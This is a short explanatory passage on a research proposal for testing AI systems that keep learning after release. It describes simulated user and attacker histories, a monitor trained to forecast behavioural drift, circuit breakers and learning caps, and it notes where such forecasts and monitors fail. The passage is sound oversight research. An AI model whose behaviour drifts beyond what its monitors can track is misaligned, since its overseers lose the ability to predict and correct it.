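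Pacchiardi and colleagues would instead test how a system changes. Before release, evaluators would run copies through long simulated histories with ordinary users and attackers, pausing the learning at intervals to measure behaviour. They would use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy's behaviour will change. The forecasts would fail if tiny differences in experience led to very different behaviour, as small disturbances do in the weather. A hundred harmless simulated histories also can't rule out a rare sequence of inputs that leads to dangerous behaviour.

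To limit these problems, the same researchers recommend capping how much a system can learn so that its behaviour stays predictable, and adding circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer track the system. They acknowledge that these controls would be voluntary and that market pressure would persuade only some developers to adopt them.
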